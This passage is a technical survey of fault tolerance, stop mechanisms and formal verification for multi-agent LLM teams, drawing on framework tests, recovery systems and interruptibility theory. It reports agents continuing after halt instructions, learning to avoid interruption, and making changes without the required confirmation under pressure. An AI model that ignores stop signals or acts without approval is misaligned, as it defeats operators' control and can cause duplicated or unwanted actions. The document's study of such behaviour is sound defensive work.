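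Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when a second "yes" arrives for a question the manager has already answered. It could be an accidental duplicate, which the program should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the step again on a new branch. If a duplicate and a deliberate request look identical, no program can handle both cases correctly, and one that guesses at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Khan therefore also requires a way for the caller to mark an answer as the start of a new branch.

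The six properties only forbid bad outcomes, so a framework that never resumed anything would satisfy them all. Khan also requires that a run eventually finish, which rules this out.

The tests use ordinary Python functions in place of language-model agents, so variation in a model's output can't explain a repeated action. In a typical test, one step performs an action, the run pauses for a human decision, and a later step acts on that decision. The test program interrupts the run, or simulates a crash by raising an error or killing the process at a chosen point. It then resumes the run and counts how many times each action happened. Some tests also keep the count in a separate database, because a framework's own records may look right even when an action has happened twice.

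### What Khan found

Khan ran 47 numbered tests on releases installed in July 2026. Not every test applied to every framework.

| Framework | Finished work after a resume | Badly formed data | Two answers to one saved question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated after a crash, not after an interrupt | Saved without an error | Second answer ignored |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Not repeated in one design; repeated in another, as its documentation warns | Rejected | Each answer has its own outcome |
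| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated | Not tested | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Can't resume after a crash during a step | Rejected | Not tested |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated when a program loads a saved state | Rejected | Not tested |

According to LangGraph's documentation, it stores the results of finished nodes so that a resumed run won't execute them again. It skips those nodes after an interrupt, but after a crash it reran a finished task even though the result was on disk. In one test, Khan killed the process after each of five save operations, using a separate run each time. LangGraph repeated finished work in all four cases where the run was incomplete.

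CrewAI's errors can be harder to spot. In one test, the first step adds 1 to a counter, the second adds 10, and the process crashes during the second. CrewAI has two ways of saving. With one, the final count was 12 instead of 11 because the first step ran twice. The other is documented as resuming "without re-running completed work", but the first step ran twice there too. The count was still 11 because the framework had rebuilt the counter from its starting value. If the first step had paid a refund, the customer would have received two while the team's records looked correct.

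In a test of invalid data, a LangGraph step put an empty value into a list that should contain only text, and LangGraph saved it. No error appeared when the faulty step was the last one. When it was in the middle, an error appeared one round later, after the bad record had been saved to disk, and attempts to read that run's state also failed.

LangGraph also mishandled a second answer to the same question. It stored the new answer but continued with the old one. Khan repeated this test with agents that used two Claude models, and the same thing happened in all 80 runs. In an earlier run of this kind, the tool acted a second time with the old value. A manager who went back to change a refund from $500 to $50 could therefore send a second $500.

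### One approval and several processes

An approval can also reach more than one process. For example, the manager clicks "approve", the page times out, and the company's software passes the same approval to a second worker. Khan tested this by having 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run from a shared database. The processes started together or up to 25 milliseconds apart, using one of two kinds of database. Khan tested 40 combinations of process count, start timing and database, ten times each.

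The action should have happened once per run, or 400 times in total. It happened 2,628 times, and would have happened 2,640 times if every process had carried it out. Khan reports this as saturation, the average number of times the action happened per run divided by the number of processes. With 16 processes, correct behaviour would give a saturation of 1/16, or about 0.06. Saturation was 1.0 in 36 of the 40 combinations and never fell below 0.933.

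Each process acts because it reads that the question is still open, and LangGraph doesn't reliably record the answer as used until the step has finished. A slower step therefore leaves more time for duplicates. In one test, all four processes carried out a two-second step even though their arrivals were spread over a full second. Model calls often take two seconds or more, so agents are particularly prone to this problem. Afterwards, LangGraph's saved state shows only one of the branches, and the repeated actions appear only in the external count.

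Khan's repair makes each process claim the question in the shared database, which accepts only one claim, much as git settled conflicting claims in the C compiler project. In the first version, a process made its claim when it wrote the answer, so the database refused the losing process only after that process had acted. The second version moves the claim to when a process reads the saved state, before the step runs, and the action then happened once in each of the ten runs on each database. The repair is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to resume a run and to inspect one, so inspecting a paused run would use up the claim.

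An explicit structure makes it possible to define what resuming correctly means. Khan could write tests because the steps, questions and answers are objects that a program can identify. In the transcript version, a tester would have to decide what the Reviewer's sentence meant before checking whether the Executor resumed with the right view of the approval. LangGraph has these objects but still failed several tests. AutoGen's results were clean partly because its role is limited, since it gives the saved state to the developer to store.

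Khan ran the same kind of workload on DBOS, a library that records each step's result in a database and reuses the results after a crash. DBOS passed every test Khan tried, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to process an answer. According to Khan, Temporal, an established system of the same kind, may repeat external actions and relies on the developer to supply idempotency keys.

Khan, the study's only author, also wrote the repair. The tests and formal models are private until publication, though reviewers can request access. Khan reran the tests on other machines but doesn't count this as an independent reproduction. Khan also doesn't estimate how often these failures happen in real use, which can't be inferred from one crash test in a small program.

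The results apply to the releases of July 2026, and later ones may behave differently. LangGraph had already fixed two other faults that appeared in its 1.1 releases, and version 2 of pydantic-graph no longer includes the saving feature that Khan tested. However, LangGraph ignored second answers and saved invalid data in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

### Files and running programs

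A framework could pass all of these tests and still lose the changes that the agents' commands made to their computer. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that LangGraph's checkpoints can't undo such changes. If the Executor has installed a package and started a test server, and the run resumes on a new machine, the restored transcript will mention the package and the server even though the machine doesn't have them.

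To measure how much this matters, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, took 50 tasks that an agent had solved without trouble from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and caused one failure at a random point in each. They then tried different ways to recover, once by replaying the model's recorded replies and once with a live model.

| What they restored | Tasks solved, recorded replies | Tasks solved, live model |
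|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |

A live model can detect and repair what is missing, which may be why it did better with only the conversation. But once the restored computer differed from the original, some of the agent's corrections made the run diverge further. Starting over solved the tasks but increased the median time by 55% to 81%.

Saving the whole computer after every turn is correct too, but it can be slow when many agents share a machine. Wu and colleagues found that more than 75% of turns left nothing that needed saving, for instance because the agent had only read a file. You can't identify these turns from the name of the tool call, since running a script may change anything or nothing. Their system, Crab, therefore monitors what the operating system does. After each turn, it saves the files, the running programs, both or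 neither, depending on what has changed since the last save.

Crab does most of this work while the agent is waiting for the model. If the model replies before the save is complete, Crab holds the reply back so the agent can't continue from an unsaved state. In tests with 100 tasks per setup, recorded replies and one crash per task, Crab recovered correctly every time and added at most 1.9% to the running time. When 96 agents shared a machine, runs that saved everything after each turn took up to 3.78 times as long as a run without faults. *Planarian* (2026) describes a newer system that also combines saved files with saved programs.

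Crab sometimes restores an agent whose memory is older than its files. The agent then requests the same replies from the model again, and Crab returns stored copies without repeating the actions. Wu and colleagues call this fast-forwarding, and it keeps the agent from editing a file twice.

If a crash interrupts a command and the agent works from outside the restored computer, Crab sends the command again. This is safe for a command that only edits local files, because Crab has already restored them to their earlier state. But if the command was paying a refund, the bank may receive it twice, as in any at-least-once recovery without an idempotency key.

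### When a program may undo part of a run

When only one part of the work has gone wrong, repeating everything would be wasteful. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant whose first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and whose second picks a time and sends invitations. The invitations go out before anyone discovers that the first subtask used an outdated calendar. A framework can restore the first subtask's checkpoint and run it again, but the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

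Their system, DART, checks whether a partial rollback is admissible before it allows one. A saved point qualifies only if it passes four tests:

1. The program can still identify which occurrence of which subtask failed.
2. The subtask had reached a complete result at that point.
3. Restoring it would repeat only that subtask.
4. The rules for its external effects allow a rollback.

DART also blocks the rollback if a later, finished subtask has already used the result. If no saved point is suitable, it reruns the whole task.

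In one test, a failure occurred after the agent had submitted a schedule. Restoring a checkpoint in a LangGraph-based system never succeeded. Rerunning everything worked but repeated a median of 25.5 actions, while DART succeeded by repeating one. In a safety check of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, seven because of external effects and five because of later work. Yang and colleagues found no unsafe rollback among the 35 and no unnecessary block among the 12. Even if the 35 were a random sample, finding no unsafe rollbacks would be compatible with a true rate as high as 8%.

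DART depends on people to review each subtask's boundaries and the rules for its effects. It also responds only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so it wouldn't detect an outdated calendar. Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as always safe, which seems too strong, because in the calendar example a rerun could send a second set of invitations and leave the first in place. The program would also have to cancel the first set. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed this approach for databases in 1987 as "sagas", which pair each step with another that compensates for it.

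The payment team faces the same problem if the Planner has read an old configuration file and the Executor has applied the resulting change. Rolling back only the Planner would produce a new plan while the server still ran with the change from the old plan. In the linked version, a program can follow the links to find that the Reviewer and the Executor both used the old plan. In the transcript version, every later speaker has read that plan, so a cautious program would have to block the rollback even if only one of them had relied on it.

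## How can a running team of agents be stopped?

An operator may want to stop the payment-server team in one of three ways. If the Executor is damaging the live server, everything should halt immediately. If the company only needs the machine for something else, the team can halt at the next safe point, when no tool call is in progress and the program has saved the latest results. If only the Reviewer is unreliable, the operator may want to withdraw it while the other agents continue working.

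An immediate halt can cut off a tool halfway through editing a file. Waiting for a safe point avoids that but lets the current step finish, which may be the harmful one. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, part of the documentation for the Eino framework, describes a stop that combines the two, waiting for a safe point but switching to immediate cancellation after a set time, such as five seconds. The switch also terminates nested sub-agents, which a plain safe-point stop doesn't do by default.

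### What a stop has to do

Suppose the Executor has started a fourth agent, a Tester, which sends trial payments after each change. The Executor also holds a lock on the configuration file so that nothing else can edit it. To stop this team, a program has to:

1. find every agent, including the Tester;
2. reach each one, even on another machine;
3. deal with actions under way;
4. release the locks;
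5. dispose of unread messages.

The first job is easy if the program keeps a register of which agent started which. The program follows the entries from the Executor to the Tester, then to any agents further down. It can then cancel the Executor and all its descendants, whatever their models output. For example, *Cancel While Member Runs*, from the Agno framework, shows that cancelling a team's run also cancels the member at work. The program has to refuse new starts before it lists the agents to cancel, because otherwise the Tester could start another agent after the list is made.

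A complete stop also has to account for work that may no longer belong to a running agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a task can leave behind remote subtasks, queue entries, scheduled jobs and credentials it passed on. If the Executor has scheduled a server restart for midnight, killing every agent at 11 p.m. won't prevent the restart.

A stop signal may also fail to reach an agent on another machine, so some designs give agents permissions that run out. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials for child agents that work only while the parent agent keeps proving that it is still running. When the proofs end, the child loses its authority within a bounded time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations instead, because there is no clear, immediate way to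 pass a revocation down a chain of tokens that agents have passed on offline. If the Tester's credential allows five trial payments, the Tester can't send a sixth, even if the stop signal never arrives.

The program should release the Executor's lock only after the edit has finished or definitely failed. Otherwise another process could start editing the same file while the first edit is still running. The program also has to discard unread messages, or save them with the rest of the checkpoint if the team will resume, because an old approval could otherwise trigger a change that nobody wants any more.

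### A stop just after the approval

Suppose the operator presses stop one second after the Reviewer approves a change. What happens next depends on how far the approval has got.

| Moment of the stop | Linked version | Transcript version |
|---|---|---|
| The Executor hasn't read the approval | The program closes the link and voids the approval | The loop can skip the Executor's turn, but the approval stays in the transcript and may count again after a restart |
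| The Executor's model is writing its reply | The program discards the reply and any tool call in it | The loop can do the same if it checks for a stop before running tools; a stop message in the transcript comes too late for this reply |
| The Executor has sent the change to the server | The program keeps the lock, waits for the result and records it | The server may change in the same way, but someone has to read the transcript to find out that a change was under way |

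Neither version can cancel a change that has already reached the server. The linked version can only report it and perhaps start a second change that reverses it.

Stopping a prompt-coordinated team doesn't require the agents' cooperation either. A process manager, a program that starts and kills other programs, can kill the loop that runs all three agents, which may be simpler than cancelling them one by one. The explicit design adds a record of which agents are running and what is half done. Its register lists the Tester, its links show that an approval is pending, and its record of tool calls shows a change in progress. After killing the prompt-coordinated team, the operator would have to work these out from the conversation and the state of the server.

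The effect of a shutdown also depends on which part the operator shuts down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that stopping the model leaves the agent's program running, with tool calls already issued, while shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to everyone else who calls it.

### When the stop is only a message

If the operator only types "Everyone stop" into the transcript, the team stops only if every model reads the message and follows it. If each of 20 agents did so 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole team would stop about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

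Models have trouble with instructions that change partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or retracted a request, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. But the study tested single agents, not teams, and retracting one request differs from ordering an agent to stop.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a more direct test in which an agent receives a halt instruction while checking a server's health. The test records how many further commands the agent runs, if any, and whether its final message mentions the halt. Both records matter because an agent could acknowledge the halt and still run another command. Testing a team would require the same records for every agent. No published study appears to measure how completely a whole team obeys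 a halt instruction that arrives only as text.

### What current software specifies

Agents built by different companies can exchange work through the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Each piece of work is a task with a state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists states such as submitted, working, completed, failed and canceled, and the last three are final. A task can also wait for input or authorization, according to the documentation for PraisonAI, a framework that supports A2A.

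The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation for cancelling a task, but the server may reply that it can't cancel the task. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, its reference page for the operation, the client should expect no more updates "if supported", which doesn't rule out further actions. Agno's *Cancel Team Task* warns that the "canceled" status only acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that a worker has stopped. The client may have no way to check, because A2A lets agents keep their plans and tools private. A2A also has no operation for cancelling all tasks at once. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock* that an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually.

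OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a program cancel a streamed run, which delivers its output as it goes. The run stops immediately by default, but the program can ask it to stop after the current turn instead. As described in a code change proposed by the contributor habema (2025), this second option lets any tools the model has called finish before the run saves its session and exits. The Executor's change would therefore go through if the model had already requested it. An immediate stop might not prevent the Executor's change either. According to Zhan and colleagues, it cancels an asynchronous tool the next time the tool pauses to wait for something, but doesn't stop a synchronous tool, which runs to the end without pausing.

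In Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature, a lead session starts several teammates, each with its own context. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes two ways to stop a teammate. The user can have the lead send a shutdown request, which the teammate can approve or reject with an explanation. If the teammate runs inside the main terminal, the user can select it and press "x". Shutdown can be slow because teammates finish their current model request or tool call first.

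Claude Code keeps a file with every member's name and ID, and the file covers the whole team because teammates can't start teammates of their own. A stopped member may not stay stopped, though. If Claude messages a teammate in the main terminal that is no longer running, the program restarts it with its saved conversation. If the user closes and resumes the whole session, these teammates are lost, but the lead may still try to message them. Anthropic advises telling the lead to start new ones. The task list survives, so a task that a lost teammate had claimed could still appear to be in progress.

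### Do actions end when the program reports a stop?

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the requirement that no external action of a run may take effect after the caller learns that the run has stopped. Ordinary functions again stood in for models. Khan started a tool, cancelled the run, and checked whether the tool's action still took effect after the framework reported the cancellation.

A blocking tool still acted after cancellation in all five Python frameworks tested (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI) when it ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three of these frameworks where Khan tried them, but not in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. A developer who rewrites a tool as a blocking function could therefore prevent it from being stopped,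 even without changing the links between agents. In Temporal, the system that records each step's result, a blocking step also acted after cancellation, while one that regularly checked in with the server received the cancellation and did nothing.

Khan also examined which actions LangGraph stops when one step pauses for a human decision. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same round as the pause went ahead during it, while none of the 331 actions on parallel branches in later rounds did. So if the payment company runs "ask the manager" and "apply the change" in the same round, the change will go through even if the manager says no.

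Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every external action must pass through. After a cancellation, the gate refuses further actions from that run, so a leftover thread can keep computing but can't change the server. The gate adds about a millisecond to each write. It works only if no tool can bypass it, and the evidence for it comes from its developer.

### Withdrawing one agent

An agent may have authority from more than one source. Suppose both the Executor and a security agent have authorized the Tester. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing individual authorizations, so that an agent remains active as long as another path still authorizes it. Withdrawing either authorization alone leaves the Tester running, but withdrawing both has to stop it, so the program must consider simultaneous withdrawals together.

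Withdrawing an agent also doesn't remove what other agents have already read from it. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a planner gave a smart-home assistant a faulty schedule. By the time an alert reported the fault, 15 seconds after the assistant began work, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong commands to a lamp, and 13 more would follow. Clearing a queue of pending commands would have prevented little, because agents had issued only one of the 76 bad actions that were still preventable at the time of an alert.

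The Airlock system records which agent reads what. After an alert, it traces which agents the bad output has reached, then either pauses them all or looks for the least disruptive set of permissions and tasks to block. The table compares both versions with the controls in A2A and LangGraph, mostly on teams of seven agents. A run counts as clean if no agent acts on bad data after the alert.

| Response to the alert | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
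|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, pause every affected agent | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, block selectively | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The "agents" in this comparison were programs that followed fixed plans, and the test supplied an alert that correctly named the faulty output. Real alerts may be late or wrong. In separate runs with language models preparing meeting rooms, neither version of Airlock let a wrong command through after the alert. When the fault reached the whole team, pausing every affected agent left all six users' questions unanswered, while selective blocking let the assistant answer five correctly.

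In its main tests, on small teams, Airlock confirmed that it had cut off the bad data in a median of 0.18 seconds, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of the runs that reached confirmation. With 63 agents, machines confirmed individual stop commands in about 40 milliseconds, but the records of who had read what typically arrived 27 to 91 seconds late. None of these 22 runs reached confirmation, and only one was clean. On this evidence, finding the affected agents slows a selective stop more than reaching them does. No study seems to have timed a stop on both explicitly coordinated and prompt-coordinated versions of the same team.

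### What agents learn from being stopped

Separate theoretical work covers how interruptions affect training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, so if an operator often interrupts it before it collects one, it may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses how to prevent this.

In their definition, the agent normally follows a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions. The variable *I* is 1 when the operator presses the stop button and 0 otherwise. At time *t*, the agent switches to a fixed interruption policy, such as doing nothing, with probability *I* · *θ*ₜ. The value of *θ*ₜ rises towards 1, but slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns a policy that would be optimal without any further interruptions.

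Q-learning, a standard method, meets this definition if the agent explores enough. It estimates *Q*(*x*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *x*. After receiving reward *r* and reaching state *y*, it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* maxₐ′ *Q*(*y*, *a*′)]

Here *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is the weight on future rewards. The maximum is the value of the agent's best next action, even if the operator halts the agent instead, so the halt doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent really takes next, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change makes it safely interruptible too.

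This guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents that learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) replaces the condition about optimal policies with two others. First, the agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate must not depend on *θ*.

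Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent sees what all the others do and they explore enough. It can fail to meet them if agents see only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so choosing 0 earns the first agent a reward 10% of the time. If the operator forces the second agent to choose 1 in half of the rounds, this falls to 5%. The first agent can't see the interruptions, so it learns a lower value for 0 than it would have without them. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that both conditions hold again if every agent is told when any agent has been interrupted and ignores those steps in its training.

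These results concern what agents learn from interruptions, not whether a stop signal reaches them. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". That may be true of one program on one machine, but Khan's tests suggest it is not true of tools running on separate threads.

The payment team's models don't change their parameters during a run, so the theory applies only if the company later trains a model on its records. The proofs cover tables of values over a finite number of states, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The proof also requires that the chance of an interruption depend only on the state and the actions, not on how the step turns out. Otherwise, leaving interrupted runs out of the training data can bias the data. For example, if the operator stops the team whenever a change breaks the server, and the company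 discards those runs, the model will train on data in which changes hardly ever break the server.

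## What can be proved about a team whose members are unpredictable?

Suppose the payment company runs the transcript version of its team 300 times on test servers, and the Executor never applies a change without approval. If *p* is the true failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

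(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

So even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%. If the team makes 100 changes a day, one a day could be unapproved. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it edited a prompt or switched models.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a single agent on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent handles airline bookings, and its instructions forbid it to change one until the customer has explicitly said yes. With cooperative simulated customers, an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 followed this rule in all 50 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the rate of violations. When the simulated customers instead answered the first request for confirmation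 with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", the agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, or 23%.

The benchmark's scores did not reflect most of these violations. In the first set of runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change got full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. For the payment company, 300 clean runs with a patient Planner are therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a day when the Planner reports that customers can't pay.

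### Model calls as opaque steps

A proof can cover every condition at once if it doesn't depend on what the models write. Bollig and colleagues treat each model call as an opaque step, a function that may return any value of its declared type. If the Reviewer's call must return true or false, it may return either, with or without a good reason. They treat tool calls and human decisions the same way. The proof then has to show that the messages around these steps behave properly in every case.

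A proof that covers every possible output removes the need to estimate probabilities. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the proof covers all of them, including some that 300 test runs would probably miss. However, it can only establish what holds for every possible output. It can show that no change goes ahead before the Reviewer's call returns true, but not that the call returns true only for safe changes.

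### From one workflow to a program for each agent

Bollig and colleagues start from message sequence charts, a standard notation for communication protocols. Each chart shows a single run. Each agent has a vertical line, called its lifeline, with its steps in order from top to bottom, and each message is an arrow from one lifeline to another. In a valid chart, every received message has a matching send, and no chain of steps and messages leads back to its own start.

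A developer writes one global workflow that describes the charts for all possible runs. The workflow consists of messages, actions by single agents, conditionals and loops. Every conditional and loop has a named owner. For example, "if approved@Reviewer" means that the Reviewer alone decides which branch the team takes, using only its own variables.

Projection then derives each agent's local program by going through the workflow one statement at a time. A message from *A* to *B* becomes a send in *A*'s program and a receive in *B*'s. An action goes only into the program of the agent that performs it. For a decision, the other agents can't see the variables of the agent that owns it, so projection adds control messages. The owner sends "true" or "false" to every other agent that has something to do in either branch, and those agents wait for this message before they continue. Each control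 message carries a reserved tag, so a program can't confuse it with an ordinary message.

A small example shows why these messages are necessary. In each round of a loop, *A* tosses a coin and *B* performs a step, and the loop continues as long as the last toss was heads. Both agents must complete the same number of rounds, but the workflow contains no message between them. After three rounds, *B*'s program has the same information whether *A*'s last toss was heads or tails, so it can't determine whether to start a fourth. The projected programs solve this with control messages:

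```
A's program:
    while heads:
        send true to B
        toss the coin
    send false to B

B's program:
    while the message from A is true:
        perform the step
```

If there are three rounds, *A* sends "true" three times and then "false". The same problem arises if *A* is a model that decides whether a draft needs more work and *B* is an agent that does some of that work. In a team of *n* agents, each decision requires at most *n* − 1 control messages. These messages require no extra model calls, so they probably use few resources compared with the models.

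### What the theorem guarantees

In a deadlock, every unfinished agent is waiting for another, so none can act. Suppose a developer writes the agents' programs by hand. If the Executor's program waits for the Reviewer's verdict before running a test, and the Reviewer's program waits for the test result before giving a verdict, both will wait forever.

Bollig and colleagues call a set of projected programs deadlock-free if every partial run of the programs can be extended to a complete run. They prove that projecting a well-typed workflow always produces deadlock-free programs. A workflow is well typed if senders and receivers agree on the types of their messages, each action returns values of the right type, and each condition uses only its owner's variables.

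They also prove that the programs do what the workflow describes. Removing the control messages from any complete run of the programs leaves a run of the workflow, and every run of the workflow can be obtained this way.

The main difficulty in the proof is that agents move on at different times. In a workflow with two parts, one agent may start the second while another is still working on the first. The Zipper lemma shows that the team can always finish the first part in a way that is consistent with whatever it has done in the second. Deadlock-freedom follows from this lemma. Lean 4, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified all the results. The check covers the mathematical definitions but not ZipperGen, the Python software that implements them, so a bug in ZipperGen could still cause a deadlock.

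The theorem assumes that links deliver every message in order and never fill up, and that every loop eventually ends. Because it covers only finite runs, it guarantees that a run can always finish, not that it will. If a Planner keeps revising its plan until the Reviewer approves, the workflow counts as deadlock-free because the next round could always end in approval. In practice, the Reviewer could keep rejecting the plan until the team's budget ran out. A developer can prevent this with a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds.

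*Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (2026) uses a different definition of deadlock-freedom, in which every reachable state is either finished or allows another step. A team that goes on forever meets this definition. Bollig and colleagues require that an ending be possible, but they assume that every loop can end, so the practical difference is small for a team that argues endlessly.

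The transcript version of the payment team can't deadlock in this way, because its loop always calls some agent next. The three agents could still take turns writing that they are waiting for one another. For this team, a guarantee about the order of events matters more than freedom from deadlock, because a server outage does more harm than a stalled run.

### A review that doesn't block the change

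The workflow with which Bollig and colleagues open their paper shows how a chart makes such an order visible. Projection gives its four agents these programs:

| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make a plan and choose whether it needs review. Send the choice to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. If the choice is yes, send the plan to the Reviewer; if not, record that there was no review. Then send the plan to the Executor. |
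| Reviewer | Wait for the Planner's choice. If it is yes, receive the plan, review it and send a critique to the Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan from the Planner, execute it and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the Planner's choice. If it is yes, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

The Orchestrator needs the control message because it might otherwise handle whichever message arrives first. A quick Executor could deliver its result before the Reviewer had opened the plan. Because the Orchestrator's record of the critique starts as "no review", the Orchestrator might then write in its summary that nobody had reviewed the plan. Tests could easily miss this fault, for example if the company replaced the human Reviewer with a fast stand-in and the critique always arrived first.

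The Executor gets no control message because it does the same thing in both cases. In the chart, one step must come before another only if a path leads from the first to the second, down lifelines and along arrows. This is Lamport's happened-before relation. The only path from "review the plan" leads to the Orchestrator's summary, not to "execute the plan", so execution may come before, during or after the review.

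A chart can also show problems that a list of links can't. Suppose the Reviewer receives a plan, forwards it to the Executor, and only then reviews it. Every path from the Planner to the Executor goes through the Reviewer, so the team passes the earlier test of deleting the Reviewer and searching for another path. But the chart shows the forwarding step above the review on the Reviewer's lifeline, so the Executor can make the change before the plan has been reviewed.

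To make approval a true gate, it isn't enough to send the critique to the Executor as well. The Executor's program would then wait for the critique, but it would execute the plan even if the critique was that the change would take down the server. The Planner could also still choose to skip the review. The following workflow, in the notation of Bollig and colleagues, fixes both problems:

```
act Planner : plan = make_plan(task)
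msg Planner(plan) -> Reviewer(plan)
act Reviewer : approved = review_plan(plan)
if approved@Reviewer then {
    msg Reviewer(plan) -> Executor(plan)
    act Executor : result = execute_plan(plan)
    msg Executor(result) -> Orchestrator(result)
} else {
    msg Reviewer("rejected") -> Orchestrator(result)
}
act Orchestrator : summary = finalize(result)
```

The Executor's program now has to wait for the Reviewer's decision, and "execute the plan" exists only in the branch for approval. If the Reviewer rejects the plan, a control message ends the wait. Any complete run of the projected programs matches a run of this workflow, so the Executor executes the plan only after the Reviewer approves it. This also holds for runs that stop early, since each is the beginning of a complete run.

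The Reviewer's model also can't approve one plan and forward another, because its call returns only true or false and the program forwards the text that the model reviewed.

The gate slows the team down. If a human review takes an hour, every change waits an hour that the original workflow could use. The company could recover some of that time by having the Executor try the plan on a copy of the server during the review, so that only the live change has to wait.

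The proof also assumes that only the Executor can change the server. If the Planner's model edited the configuration inside "make_plan", the chart would show only that the Planner made a plan.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a newer ZipperGen prototype that allows more elaborate conditions. Before a chosen branch starts, the prototype can check a condition on what the deciding agent has learned through earlier messages. The paper's example is a guard on merging code after a review. In the payment team, such a guard could block a change if the Executor had heard about a later rejection, but not if the message about it was still on its way.

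ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* also shows parallel branches, such as one loop that handles email and another that handles chat. The page describes coordination in ZipperGen as deadlock-free by construction. However, the language in Bollig and colleagues' theorem includes neither parallel branches nor these new conditions, so the theorem alone doesn't cover workflows that use either.

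### Workflows that a model writes during a run

Developers can't always write the workflow in advance. Asking a model to write a separate program for each agent would be risky, because every send would need a matching receive in every branch and under every possible timing. Bollig and colleagues avoid this by having the model write only the global workflow.

The planning model receives a description of the job, the names of the available workers, the rules of the language, a list of permitted actions and the input values. It writes a workflow, and ZipperGen checks the syntax, types and data flow. In the experiment below, a rejected workflow went back to the model with the error message. ZipperGen projects and runs an accepted workflow as if a person had written it. The guarantee still holds because the theorem covers every well-typed workflow. The new workflow has its own agents, can't read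 the variables of the workflow that called it, and returns only a declared result.

The researchers tried this with the expression (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − *x*), where *x* was 2 or 3. The model had to write a workflow that divided the calculation among three calculator agents. When *x* is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole answer as 0 in that case. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts each.

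| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave −10 instead of 0 because they replaced only the last term with 0. The models are old, and newer ones would probably get more workflows accepted. But GPT-4.1's workflows passed every check at the first attempt and still gave the wrong answer in four runs out of ten, so passing the checks is poor evidence that a workflow is correct.

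For the payment team, a workflow that skips the approval gate and sends the Planner's plan straight to the Executor would also be well typed and deadlock-free, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that changes are approved. The company could prevent unapproved changes by leaving the action that changes the server off the planning model's list. A generated workflow could then investigate the problem and return a proposed change, which a workflow written by a person would send through review.

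### Session types and choreographies

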